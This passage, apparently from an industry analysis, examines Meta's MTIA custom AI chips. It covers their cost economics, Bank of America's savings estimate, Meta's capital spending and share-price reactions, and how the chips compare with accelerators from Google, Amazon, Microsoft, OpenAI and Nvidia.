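When Meta signed the Nvidia agreement in February, SiliconANGLE wrote that the deal raised doubts about Meta's in-house hardware. That interpretation treats MTIA as a replacement for GPUs, which makes every large GPU order look like a sign of failure. Meta has encouraged this view to some extent. Bloomberg Law reported in March that one of Meta's aims for the new chips was to reduce its reliance on outside chipmakers.

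Meta moved some recommendation models from GPUs to MTIA 200, one at a time, and reported a lower cost for them. But its total GPU purchases have kept growing, and it has no chip of its own for training large generative models.

Meta's own description suggests that MTIA is more a supplement to other companies' chips than a replacement for them. Zhang and colleagues write that using several kinds of chip lets Meta switch to whichever is cheapest, reduces its exposure to supply problems, and lets it match each model to suitable hardware. They also mention avoiding dependence on a single vendor. Meta can do all of this without moving most of its work to MTIA.

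Which description is more accurate also depends on what limits Meta's growth. If Meta is short of chips, each MTIA rack adds capacity Meta could not have bought elsewhere. If it is short of powered data-centre space, each MTIA rack takes up space a GPU rack could have used.

Having its own chips should also help Meta negotiate, though this is an inference and Meta has not claimed it. A buyer that can move work to another chip has a better chance of getting a discount. AMD's warrant shows how much a supplier may offer for a large order, but AMD also offered it because it was trying to catch up with Nvidia.

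MTIA probably gives Meta less influence over Nvidia. Meta accounted for only about 9% of Nvidia's revenue in February, according to Bloomberg, and other customers are competing for the same GPUs. For training the Muse models, Meta could threaten to use AMD's or Google's chips instead, but not MTIA. MTIA should help most in negotiations over GPUs for inference and recommendation models, where Meta could do without some of them.

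## What the chips may save Meta, and how investors responded

Bargaining power is hard to price, but the direct saving from MTIA is the difference between what Meta pays for a unit of useful work on GPUs and on its own chips. Meta has not published this figure for the four new chips or a total saving for the company, so outsiders have to rely on estimates.

### The cost of a unit of work

For any accelerator, the calculation is:

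cost per unit of work = (design cost ÷ number of chips + purchase price + yearly running cost × years in service) ÷ (work per year at full load × utilisation × years in service)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's capacity that its owner uses. A GPU's purchase price includes a share of the design cost, while Meta pays for the whole design of an MTIA chip and for its software.

The numbers in this example are invented. A GPU costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network, and $4,000 a year to run. A custom chip is 80% as fast and costs $17,500 to buy and $3,200 a year to run. Its design and software cost $1 billion, which adds $2,500 to the cost of each of the 400,000 chips the company installs. Both chips run for five years at 60% utilisation.

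One unit of work here is what the GPU could do in a year at full load. The GPU does three units for $60,000, or $20,000 per unit. The custom chip does 2.4 units for $36,000, or $15,000 per unit, a saving of 25% per unit. The table shows how easily that saving disappears.

| Hypothetical case | Chips installed | Utilisation | Years in service | Cost per unit of work | Compared with the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
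| GPU | – | 60% | 5 | $20,000 | – |
| Custom chip as planned | 400,000 | 60% | 5 | $15,000 | 25% lower |
| Too little suitable work | 400,000 | 45% | 5 | $20,000 | Equal |
| Early replacement | 400,000 | 60% | 3 | $20,600 | 3% higher |
| Some of both | 400,000 | 50% | 4 | $20,500 | 2.5% higher |
| Small production run | 50,000 | 60% | 5 | $22,300 | 11% higher |

Low utilisation is a bigger risk for a custom chip than for a GPU. If one kind of model goes out of use, a GPU's owner can use it for other work or sell it. MTIA has no users outside Meta, and some generations suit only part of Meta's own work.

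Meta can introduce a new generation every six months without retiring the old ones. Once it has paid for the custom chip in the example, another unit of work adds only about $6,700 in running costs, a third of the GPU's full cost. But if powered data-centre space is scarce, an old chip may occupy a place where a newer one could do several times as much work. Replacing the old chip early can then make sense, even though it wastes part of the original investment.

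Production volume is less of a concern. The custom chip in the example breaks even at about 69,000 units, and a gigawatt of MTIA is roughly half a million chips. Meta could divide that gigawatt among several generations and still make enough of each chip to break even, unless its real design costs are far above $1 billion.

The savings also depend on GPU prices. In the example, a supplier could match the custom chip by cutting its GPU price from $40,000 to $25,000. In the best case, AMD's warrant would give Meta a larger discount than that. MTIA may therefore save Meta much less compared with AMD's discounted chips than with GPUs at ordinary prices.

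### Bank of America's $8.5 billion

In September, Bank of America estimated that Meta could save about $8.5 billion in 2027 by using its own chips instead of buying from others (Duprey, 2026, *Meta Can Save $8.5 Billion in 2027*). The bank assumed that Meta would deploy 5 to 6 gigawatts of its own capacity that year for roughly $200 billion, chips would make up 60% of that cost, and MTIA would be about 40% cheaper than equivalent chips from other companies.

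Multiplying these assumptions gives savings of $48 billion, not the $8.5 billion that Duprey reports. Chips would cost $120 billion, and Meta would save 40% of that if every chip it installed were an MTIA. To save $8.5 billion, Meta would have to use MTIAs in place of about $21 billion worth of other companies' chips, or 18% of the total.

That missing 18% is plausible because it corresponds to about one gigawatt of the 5 to 6, the same amount as Meta's first commitment under its April agreement with Broadcom. The bank may have assumed that Meta would install only that gigawatt in 2027.

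If so, the estimate depends mostly on how many chips arrive in time and how much cheaper they really are:

| Assumption | Saving in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Bank of America's estimate | $8.5 billion |
| MTIA is 25% cheaper instead of 40% | $5.3 billion |
| Half of the MTIA chips arrive after 2027 | $4.3 billion |
| Both | $2.7 billion |
| Twice as many MTIA chips, 40% cheaper | $17 billion |

A delay is easy to imagine, since MTIA 500 is due only towards the end of 2027.

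The 40% figure is harder to judge. It is close to the 44% Meta reported for MTIA 200, but that chip used cheap LPDDR memory and ran recommendation models. MTIA 450 needs large amounts of HBM, which Meta has to buy just as Nvidia and AMD do, so Meta can reduce less of the chip's cost. Duprey also cites Broadcom's Hock Tan, who says custom chips outperform GPUs at half the cost. Tan's company sells custom chips, and his claim isn't specific to MTIA.

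Cheaper chips also don't reduce the other 40% of the bank's $200 billion, which presumably pays for buildings, power supply and other equipment. If MTIA chips cost 40% less than GPUs that use the same amount of power, a gigawatt of MTIA capacity would cost 24% less in total. Meta would save nothing if that capacity also did 24% less work. MTIA 200 did about as much work per watt as the GPUs Meta compared it with, but Meta has not published a comparison for MTIA 400 or its successors.

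Companies spread the cost of a server over its years in service. If the estimate is right and the servers last five years, the $8.5 billion Meta would save on purchases in 2027 would add about $1.7 billion a year to its profit before tax. The benefit to Meta's cash would come sooner, when it pays for the chips.

Meta has been less specific than the bank. In September it said that MTIA 450 would help save money and energy when running AI models, 杨 reported, without giving an amount. The News International's *Meta to deploy custom Arke and Astrid AI chips in 2027* (2026) also gave no figure, though it described lower running costs as a main aim.

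### The saving beside Meta's spending

Meta narrowed its forecast for 2026 capital spending to between $135 billion and $145 billion when it published its third-quarter results on October 21. According to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026), the lower end had been $130 billion. Capital spending covers long-lived purchases such as servers and data centres. If Meta spends $140 billion, the middle of that range, $8.5 billion would be about 6% of the year's total, or roughly three weeks of spending.

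Meta's forecast for 2026 has itself moved by more than that. Its midpoint was originally about $125 billion (TSOH Investment Research, 2026, *Meta*) and has since risen by $15 billion. Meta gave no forecast for 2027, and an error of a few percent in any estimate for that year could easily be as large as the whole MTIA saving.

Meta spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier. It spent about $86 billion in the first nine months, according to 凤凰网's *Meta三季度营收646亿美元超预期，AI投资见效，发行无投票权股票1拆2* (2026). To reach its forecast, it would need to spend $49 billion to $59 billion in the last quarter, at least 40% more than in the third. Meta has not said how much of this is for MTIA, though the quarter follows the planned start of MTIA 400 production.

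The core business is still growing quickly. Meta (2026) reported that third-quarter revenue rose 26% to $64.6 billion. Operating income fell 37% to $13 billion, mainly because of a $9.9 billion charge for a legal settlement with US states. Without that charge, operating income would have risen 11%, according to 东方财富网.

Meta's free cash flow, the money left from running the business after capital spending, fell to minus $2.1 billion from $10.6 billion a year earlier. This is not an emergency, since Meta has more than $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). But tighter cash makes a lower purchase price for chips more valuable, because Meta may otherwise have to borrow or issue shares. It is creating a new class of non-voting shares that it could use to raise money.

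Much of Meta's future spending is already fixed. TSOH Investment Research put the company's non-cancellable commitments at about $455 billion at the end of September, over $100 billion more than three months earlier. *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat* (Moadel, 2026) described the commitments as largely for computing power and data-centre leases. They may include MTIA orders, but they also include purchases that MTIA can no longer replace, however cheap the chips turn out to be.

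On the October 21 call, Mark Zuckerberg spoke at length about the cost of computing. He mentioned his goal of making Muse ten times as efficient and said lighter models in development would match the intelligence of Muse Wonder at lower cost. His opening remarks do not mention custom chips in the abridged translation that 东方财富网 published. A tenfold gain in efficiency would cut the computing needed for each task by 90%, so if Meta achieves it, better models and software will probably lower the cost of Muse far more than a 40% discount on some of the chips.

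Chief financial officer Susan Li had discussed the chips on the previous quarter's call. Duprey quotes her as saying they would provide "long term strategic flexibility and supply chain leverage" and help Meta earn better returns on its investments. Her reference to leverage suggests that MTIA improves Meta's bargaining position with its suppliers. She, too, gave no estimate of the savings.

Moadel argues that heavy spending is riskier for Meta than for Alphabet or Microsoft, which rent out computing capacity to other companies and so share the cost of their data centres. Meta still earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. Zuckerberg wants to change this by selling businesses access to Meta's models. He told investors that because training is a large fixed cost, Meta should take on as much high-margin inference as it can. Meta designed MTIA 450 and 500 for cheap inference, so the savings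 will matter more if Meta sells more AI services or if Muse attracts a very large number of free users.

### Share prices after the announcements

Broadcom's shares rose more than 3% in late trading on April 14 after it and Meta announced their expanded agreement, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta doubles down on partnership with Broadcom on custom AI processors* (2026). By then the shares were up more than 10% for the year, compared with 2% for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

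It would be natural to read the 3% as the value investors placed on the deal. But late trading takes place after the exchange has closed, with fewer buyers and sellers, and the price can change completely by the next day. Meta's own results in October are a good example:

| Time | Meta's share price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Evening of October 21, after the results | Up more than 2% | 凤凰网 |
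| The same evening | Up more than 5% | Gerut |
| Morning of October 22 | Down 3% | Moadel |
| Close on October 22 | Down 7% | Phillips |

Investors appeared to like the spending plans on the first evening, but Phillips took the fall at the close as a sign of growing concern.

When Meta was down 3% that morning, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index was down 1.6% and a fund of large technology companies was down 2.1%, so at least half of Meta's fall at that point was in line with other technology shares. Even the 7% fall was not unusual for Meta, whose shares had moved by an average of 7.4% after its previous eight quarterly reports, according to 许 in *Meta三季报前瞻*.

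Investors also react only to news they did not already expect. By April 14 they had known for more than a month that Tan expected Meta to deploy several gigawatts of custom chips. The news that day was mainly the size of the first commitment and the length of the deal. It also included Broadcom's claim about the 2-nanometre process and Tan's departure from Meta's board. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had announced an agreement with Broadcom and Google for 3.5 gigawatts of Google's chips, so hopes for Broadcom's custom-chip business were already high.

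The same problem makes it hard to measure the effect of Meta's March 11 announcement. Tan had defended the MTIA programme a week before, and Meta's large orders from Nvidia and AMD were only a few weeks old.

The July report on the start of MTIA 400 production is even harder to interpret, because it also included Meta's plan to double its computing capacity. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta to put its own AI chip into production in September*, presented the news as a further move away from Nvidia. But doubling capacity would require many GPUs, so an investor could reasonably have seen the same report as good for Nvidia.

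Share-price changes over longer periods are also hard to attribute to the chips. In the month to September 17, Meta's shares rose 18% and Broadcom's fell 11%, by Duprey's figures. On September 15, news came out that the first MTIA 450 samples were working well, which should have helped both companies. But Meta also launched its Muse agent in September, and the app quickly reached the top of the download charts. The app's success probably mattered much more to Meta's shareholders than a dozen test chips.

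### What Nvidia could lose

In the pessimistic case for Nvidia, each MTIA chip replaces a GPU that Meta would have bought. On Bank of America's assumptions, outside suppliers would then lose about $21 billion in sales in 2027. Some of the loss would fall on AMD.

The optimistic case is that the market is growing too fast for this to matter. Gerut cites a forecast from Melissa Otto of S&P Global that spending on technology infrastructure will rise from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027. The $21 billion would be about 5% of that increase. While GPUs are scarce, Nvidia may also be able to sell the ones Meta doesn't buy to other customers, and so lose nothing.

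For 2027 the optimists have the better argument if the forecast holds, but it may not. Savita Subramanian, a strategist at Bank of America, warned that market forecasts rely on AI revenue catching up with capital spending in the second half of 2027, 许 reported. If it doesn't and companies stop increasing their budgets, chipmakers will have to compete for a fixed amount of money, and $21 billion a year from one customer will be much harder to replace. Other large buyers also have their own chips, so Nvidia's total loss could be several times as large.

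Before the October results, Bank of America nevertheless recommended buying Meta's shares and set a price target of $810. But it named higher spending in 2027 as a main risk, so it evidently did not think an $8.5 billion saving would remove that concern.

### Steady orders or a few large customers

Broadcom gains from MTIA as long as Meta keeps ordering, even if Meta saves less than it hopes. If MTIA chips cost 40% less than the $21 billion of other companies' chips they would replace, Meta would pay about $13 billion for them in 2027. Part of that would go to TSMC and the memory makers, but it is still a large amount for one programme. Meta would also find it hard to switch partners before the agreement ends in 2029.

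The worry is that much of the business depends on a few customers. If Meta postponed half of its first gigawatt until 2028, Broadcom and its suppliers would lose more than $6 billion of sales in 2027. Meta has cancelled chips before, including Olympus, and may eventually do more of the work itself.

Broadcom's other large customers, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, are also spending heavily because they expect demand for AI to keep growing. If demand falls short, they are likely to cut their orders at about the same time as Meta, so having several large customers protects Broadcom less than it might seem.

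## How the chips compare with those of Google, Amazon and Microsoft

Google, Amazon and Microsoft also design their own AI chips, and in June 2026 OpenAI presented one it had developed with Broadcom. They do so for much the same reasons as Meta. Each runs a fairly small number of programs on a very large number of chips, so it can predict what a chip will have to do and spread the design cost over many units. They also want to keep some of the profit that would otherwise go to GPU sellers.

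Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to manufacture (the figures here are invented). A seller with a 75% gross margin would charge $40,000 for it, while a design partner with a 50% margin would charge $20,000. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) attributes part of OpenAI's cost advantage to paying Broadcom's margins, which are high but lower than Nvidia's.

Amazon has had an inference chip, Inferentia, since 2019, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's new MTIA lineup joins hyperscalers' unified push for dedicated inferencing chips*. Meta's first two MTIA generations ran only inference. But by 2026, agents had made inference a much bigger expense. A company pays to train a model once but pays for inference every time somebody uses it, and an agent may call the model dozens of times to finish one task. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Google's announcement of its latest chips, Vahdat says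 that interactions between agents magnify even small inefficiencies.

### The rival chips

In April 2026, Google presented two new TPUs, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference, and said both would be generally available later that year. TPU 8i has a separate engine for collectives, which does a similar job to MTIA's message engines. A TPU 8i pod has 1,152 chips, arranged as 36 groups of eight boards with four chips per board.

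NAND Research names Broadcom as the design partner for TPU 8t and MediaTek for TPU 8i, so Google depends less on a single partner than Meta does. NAND Research also lists both TPUs as 2-nanometre chips. If that is right, Google may have the first 2-nanometre custom AI chip, although Broadcom claims that position for MTIA.

Amazon's current chip is Trainium3, which its cloud division, AWS, has rented to customers since December 2, 2025. AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) lists the chip at 144 GB of memory and 2.52 PFLOPS in FP8. Amazon's in-house group Annapurna develops the chip, which Amazon uses for both training and inference.

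AWS expects the first Trainium4 servers in the second half of 2027. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reports that they will have ten times the 4-bit compute of Trainium3, five times the memory bandwidth and twice the memory capacity. That is about 24.5 TB/s and 288 GB per chip, with bandwidth close to what Meta plans for MTIA 500. A year earlier, AWS was aiming for six times the compute and four times the bandwidth. *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (智东西, 2026) reports that AI agents helped by running hundreds of power experiments, which made one important training circuit 30% more efficient in under a week.

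AWS also says Trainium4 will be twice as power-efficient as Trainium3. It probably isn't measuring efficiency as peak 4-bit compute per watt, because each Trainium4 chip would then need five times as much power as a Trainium3 chip.

Microsoft built its Maia chips for inference, and Maia 200 already runs its Copilot assistant. According to Microsoft's *Maia 200*, the chip delivers over 10 PFLOPS in 4-bit arithmetic and over 5 in FP8 within a 750-watt power limit. In October 2026, Microsoft presented Maia 300, which it will start deploying in 2027. Peddie (2026), in *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference*, reports that memory bandwidth rises 2.5-fold and compute rises by up to 36%, which would bring each chip to about 14 PFLOPS.

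OpenAI designed its chip, Jalapeño, for language-model inference, Broadcom turned the design into silicon, and the manufacturer Celestica worked on the boards and racks (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI plans to install the first systems by the end of 2026, but Shan and colleagues expect most of the scheduled production towards the end of 2027.

| Chip | Main purpose | Availability | HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | Peak compute (PFLOPS) and format | Chips in the largest scale-up group | Design partner, where known |
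|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU 8t | Training | Due during 2026 | 6.5 | 12.6, FP4 | 9,600 | Broadcom |
| Google TPU 8i | Inference | Due during 2026 | 8.6 | 10.1, FP4 | 1,152 | MediaTek |
| Amazon Trainium3 | Both | December 2025 | 4.9 | 2.5, FP8 | 144 | In-house (Annapurna) |
| Amazon Trainium4 | Both | Second half of 2027 | About 24.5 | 10 times Trainium3, FP4 | 1,152 | In-house (Annapurna) |
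| Microsoft Maia 200 | Inference | In use in 2026 | 7 | 10.1, FP4 | 6,144 | – |
| Microsoft Maia 300 | Inference | 2027 | 18 | About 14, 4-bit | 12,288 (96 per rack) | – |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | Inference | From the end of 2026 | 15.4 | 13.4, MXFP4 | 2,048 (128 per rack) | Broadcom |
| Meta MTIA 400 | General | Manufacturing planned from September 2026 | 9.2 | 12, MX4 | 72 | Broadcom |
| Meta MTIA 450 | Generative inference | First half of 2027 | 18.4 | 21, MX4 | 72 | Broadcom |

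The compute figures aren't directly comparable because they use different number formats. At 8 bits, MTIA 450 reaches 7 PFLOPS, 2.8 times Trainium3's 2.5. MTIA 450's figure of 21 PFLOPS is for a 4-bit format, so comparing it with Trainium3's 8-bit figure makes the gap look more than eightfold. Comparing two 4-bit figures can also be misleading, because a model may keep its accuracy in one company's format but not in another's. It may then have to run at 8 bits on the second chip, at half the speed or less.

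Group sizes also need careful comparison, because the companies connect their chips differently. Google connects the 9,600 chips of a TPU 8t pod in a three-dimensional torus, a grid in which each chip has direct links only to its neighbours, so data for a distant chip has to pass through others. NAND Research puts the longest route at 16 hops in a torus comparable to a TPU 8i pod. Google cut this to seven with a new layout. In an MTIA 400 rack, any chip can reach any other through a switch. But Meta's group of 72 chips is the smallest in the table, even compared with single racks of Maia 300 or Jalapeño. A model that needs 90 chips would fit into one rack of either, but on MTIA 400 it would need two racks and have to use the slower links between them.

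### Where MTIA 450 stands

Microsoft's Maia 300 is the closest match to MTIA 450. Both have 288 GB of memory and about 18 TB/s of bandwidth, and are due in 2027. Microsoft, much like Meta, has added instructions for softmax and its own version of MXFP4. Both companies put four chips in a tray and connect them with Ethernet. Because the companies have different models and products, these similarities suggest that language-model inference determines the design more than anything specific to Meta does.

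Deutscher (2026), in *Microsoft debuts multichiplet Maia 300 inference accelerator*, wrote that Maia 300 has about 20% less memory bandwidth than Nvidia's Rubin. That gap matches Rubin's original specification, but Nvidia lowered the bandwidth figure for its 72-GPU rack, and Maia 300 is about 6% behind the lower figure.

The chips differ more in their balance between arithmetic and memory bandwidth. With 4-bit weights, and ignoring the KV cache, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck in decode at a batch of about 190 users on Maia 300, 220 on Jalapeño, 285 on MTIA 450 and 290 on TPU 8i. MTIA 450 therefore has more arithmetic per byte of bandwidth than Maia 300 and Jalapeño, two of its closest rivals, even though Meta has argued that GPU makers build in more arithmetic than inference needs. The extra arithmetic should help mainly with prefill.

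Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, appears on paper to be more power-efficient than both MTIA 450 and its successor, MTIA 500, which Meta plans for the end of 2027. Jalapeño has a power limit of 700 watts, half that of MTIA 450. It provides 22 GB/s of memory bandwidth per watt, while MTIA 450 is due to provide 13 GB/s and MTIA 500 16 GB/s. Its peak 4-bit compute is 19 TFLOPS per watt, compared with 15 for MTIA 450 and 17.6 for MTIA 500. The companies may not include the same components in their power limits, so the actual gap could be smaller.

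OpenAI's speed is also awkward for Meta, which has been developing accelerators since 2020. OpenAI says it went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the hiring of the first team members, which is still fast.

### Chips for rent and chips for internal use

Google and Amazon rent their chips to outside customers, and Meta runs some of its models on Google's TPUs. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) reported in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* that in 2027 Amazon will also sell Trainium3 to companies that want to run it outside AWS.

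Microsoft's approach is less direct. It named no outside customers when it announced Maia 300, Peddie noted. But it planned to run Foundry, its service for businesses that build on AI models, on Maia 200 by the end of 2026, so those businesses would use the chip without necessarily choosing it.

OpenAI has no plans to offer its Jalapeño chip to others. Its vice president of hardware, Richard Ho, told Axios that OpenAI needs too many of the chips itself (*OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, 2026). The Decoder reported that Microsoft was expected to buy 40% of them. OpenAI had named Microsoft as a deployment partner, and both reports can be true if Microsoft installs its share in data centres that serve OpenAI.

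MTIA was for internal use only in March, and there is no clear sign that this has changed. But Meta has considered selling computing capacity, and Mark Zuckerberg wants to sell businesses access to Meta's models. If those models run on MTIA, outside companies will use the chips indirectly, as Microsoft's customers use Maia.

Google and Amazon can rent out chip capacity that their own services don't need, while Meta has no similar way to use spare MTIA capacity. But Meta's engineers only have to support the models Meta uses, whereas a cloud company has to provide software and documentation that outside customers can use.

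Outside customers also make a chip easier to judge. The research firm SemiAnalysis has tested Trainium3 with InferenceX, its public benchmark for language-model inference. Xie and colleagues say the chip delivered more performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell-generation system. Meta has not published comparable results for MTIA 400 or MTIA 450.

### One design or two

Google says it anticipated several years ago that demand for inference would grow, and later decided to build separate chips for training and inference. Google Cloud's *8th generation TPUs* explains that training needs computing speed and scale-up bandwidth, while inference needs memory bandwidth and low latency. According to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*, the training chip, TPU 8t, has 25% more peak 4-bit compute than the inference chip, TPU 8i, which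 has 32% more memory bandwidth, a third more memory and three times as much SRAM. Each chip can also do the other's work, but less efficiently.

Google and Meta agree that using one chip for both training and inference costs too much. Google can justify a separate chip for each because it trains its Gemini models on TPUs and has cloud customers who train their own models. Meta designs its newer chips around inference and has so far bought its training chips for generative AI from others. It trains its Muse models on GPUs, so its own training chip for generative AI would at first replace GPUs that already work well.

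MTIA 300, a training chip that Meta built for recommendation models, has the same amount of memory as Google's TPU 8t (216 GB) and similar memory bandwidth (6.1 TB/s versus 6.5 TB/s). But it reaches only 1.2 PFLOPS at 8-bit precision.

Amazon has started to specialise differently, adding Trainium3SR alongside Trainium3. The new chip relies on fast SRAM to generate answers with very little delay. 智东西 reports that Amazon's Ergo model reaches 2,200 tokens per second on it. Xie and colleagues write that Ergo uses 55 billion parameters per token. At four bits each, reading them 2,200 times a second would take about 60 TB/s, more than the combined memory bandwidth of three MTIA 450 chips, though speculative decoding would reduce this. Yee Jiun Song has said that Meta's current series is not meant for this low-latency market.

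OpenAI has chosen not to separate prefill, which processes the prompt, from decode, which generates the answer. Shan and colleagues explain that operators who split the two stages have to guess how many chips each will need, and that the mix of long prompts and long answers changes during the day. If 40 of 100 chips do only prefill and demand shifts towards decode, some of the 40 will be idle while users wait. Microsoft accepts that risk with Maia 300 and sizes the two pools separately, but its schedulers can bring in spare chips from other racks. Meta also supports splitting the stages on MTIA, but all the chips in an MTIA rack are alike, so Meta could in principle reassign them by changing software.

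### Are these chips replacing Nvidia's at inference?

Tom's Hardware wrote in March that custom chips were taking over high-volume, predictable inference while GPUs were still used for training. Its evidence was mainly the companies' announcements. Microsoft says Maia will become the main inference system for its own products, but neither Microsoft nor Meta has said what share of its AI work its custom chips will handle. Without these figures, outsiders can't calculate Nvidia's share of inference. They can't work it out from Nvidia's total sales either, because the same GPU can be used for inference one month and training the next.

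The purchases announced in late 2026 suggest continued demand for Nvidia's chips. On December 1, AWS chief executive Matt Garman said the company already had the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs and would add two million more within two years, Haranas reported. If all two million were Rubin GPUs running at 1,800 watts, their lower power setting, they would need 3.6 gigawatts, more than three times Meta's first commitment to MTIA.

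The AWS order of two million GPUs over two years averages about 83,000 a month. Nvidia was shipping roughly 72,000 a month in Vera Rubin racks, although the AWS order may include other Nvidia products. Nvidia had expected to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in a single quarter, nearly as much as MTIA would replace in all of 2027 on Bank of America's assumptions.

Other companies with their own chips also still buy from Nvidia. Google Cloud offers machines with Nvidia's Vera Rubin alongside its own TPUs, saying that customers have different needs. OpenAI says in *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that it will keep deploying Nvidia's chips widely, for inference as well as training.

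Nvidia could still lose share while its sales grow. Suppose the industry's inference capacity doubles from 100 to 200 units, and custom chips go from 20 units to 80. The share held by Nvidia and other GPU makers would fall from 80% to 60%, but their installed capacity would rise from 80 units to 120. The numbers are invented, but this pattern fits the evidence better than custom chips simply replacing GPUs. Maia 200, Trainium3 and Google's TPUs already do inference that GPUs could have done.

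Microsoft plans to start deploying Maia at a scale of several gigawatts in 2027, when OpenAI also plans to expand Jalapeño. OpenAI agreed with Broadcom to deploy 10 gigawatts of its own accelerators by the end of 2029 (OpenAI, 2025), but Shan and colleagues give the next goal as only 100 megawatts.

Meta already uses MTIA widely for recommendation models, so Shan and colleagues are too harsh on it when they write that its custom-chip programme and Microsoft's have not got off the ground. Their claim is closer to the truth for language models, since Meta has yet to confirm that MTIA 400 is serving Muse.

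### Nvidia's case for the GPU

At the Computex trade show in 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded to the argument for choosing chips on price. Shan and colleagues quote him as saying, "If you have 1 gigawatt of power, then throughput per watt is revenue." He added that it makes no sense to choose the wrong architecture just because the chips are cheaper.

His reasoning holds where electricity is the limit, but it does not show that the GPU is more efficient. OpenAI reported that Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems at peak throughput on three open models. Microsoft claims that Maia 300 produces 40% more tokens per megawatt than leading GPU systems, but engineers have questioned this, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026).

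Shan and colleagues thought the comparison with Blackwell was unfair because Jalapeño will compete with Rubin. They found that Jalapeño also produced more tokens per megawatt than Rubin did in July results, and about as many per dollar. OpenAI supplied the Jalapeño figures, though SemiAnalysis watched some of the tests in the lab. The tests used single requests of about 8,000 tokens with answers of about 1,000, which are much easier to serve than an agent's long series of requests.

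Nvidia's rapid improvement is a stronger point in its favour. Shan and colleagues report that a Vera Rubin rack delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of a GB200 rack, using GB200 results from 2025, when that system's software was similarly new. AWS says its Vera Rubin servers are 2.5 times as fast at inference as its GB300 servers. Trainium3 delivers more performance per dollar than GB300, but it may therefore not beat Rubin on that measure unless Rubin costs far more.

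Flexibility is another advantage of GPUs. An owner can move them from inference to training, or rent them to customers with unfamiliar models.

Nvidia's advantage in software seems to be shrinking. Developers have written programs for its CUDA system for years, but OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to get three unplanned models running fast on Jalapeño within two months. Shan and colleagues take this as a sign that CUDA may no longer protect Nvidia. Meta's KernelEvolve does similar work for MTIA. However, each new family of models needs new kernels, and the three that OpenAI tested were not the newest or largest open models. Nvidia and thousands of outside developers share that work on GPUs, while Meta must do it alone for MTIA. By the time MTIA 450 arrives, Nvidia will also have had at least several months to improve Rubin's software in customers' data centres.
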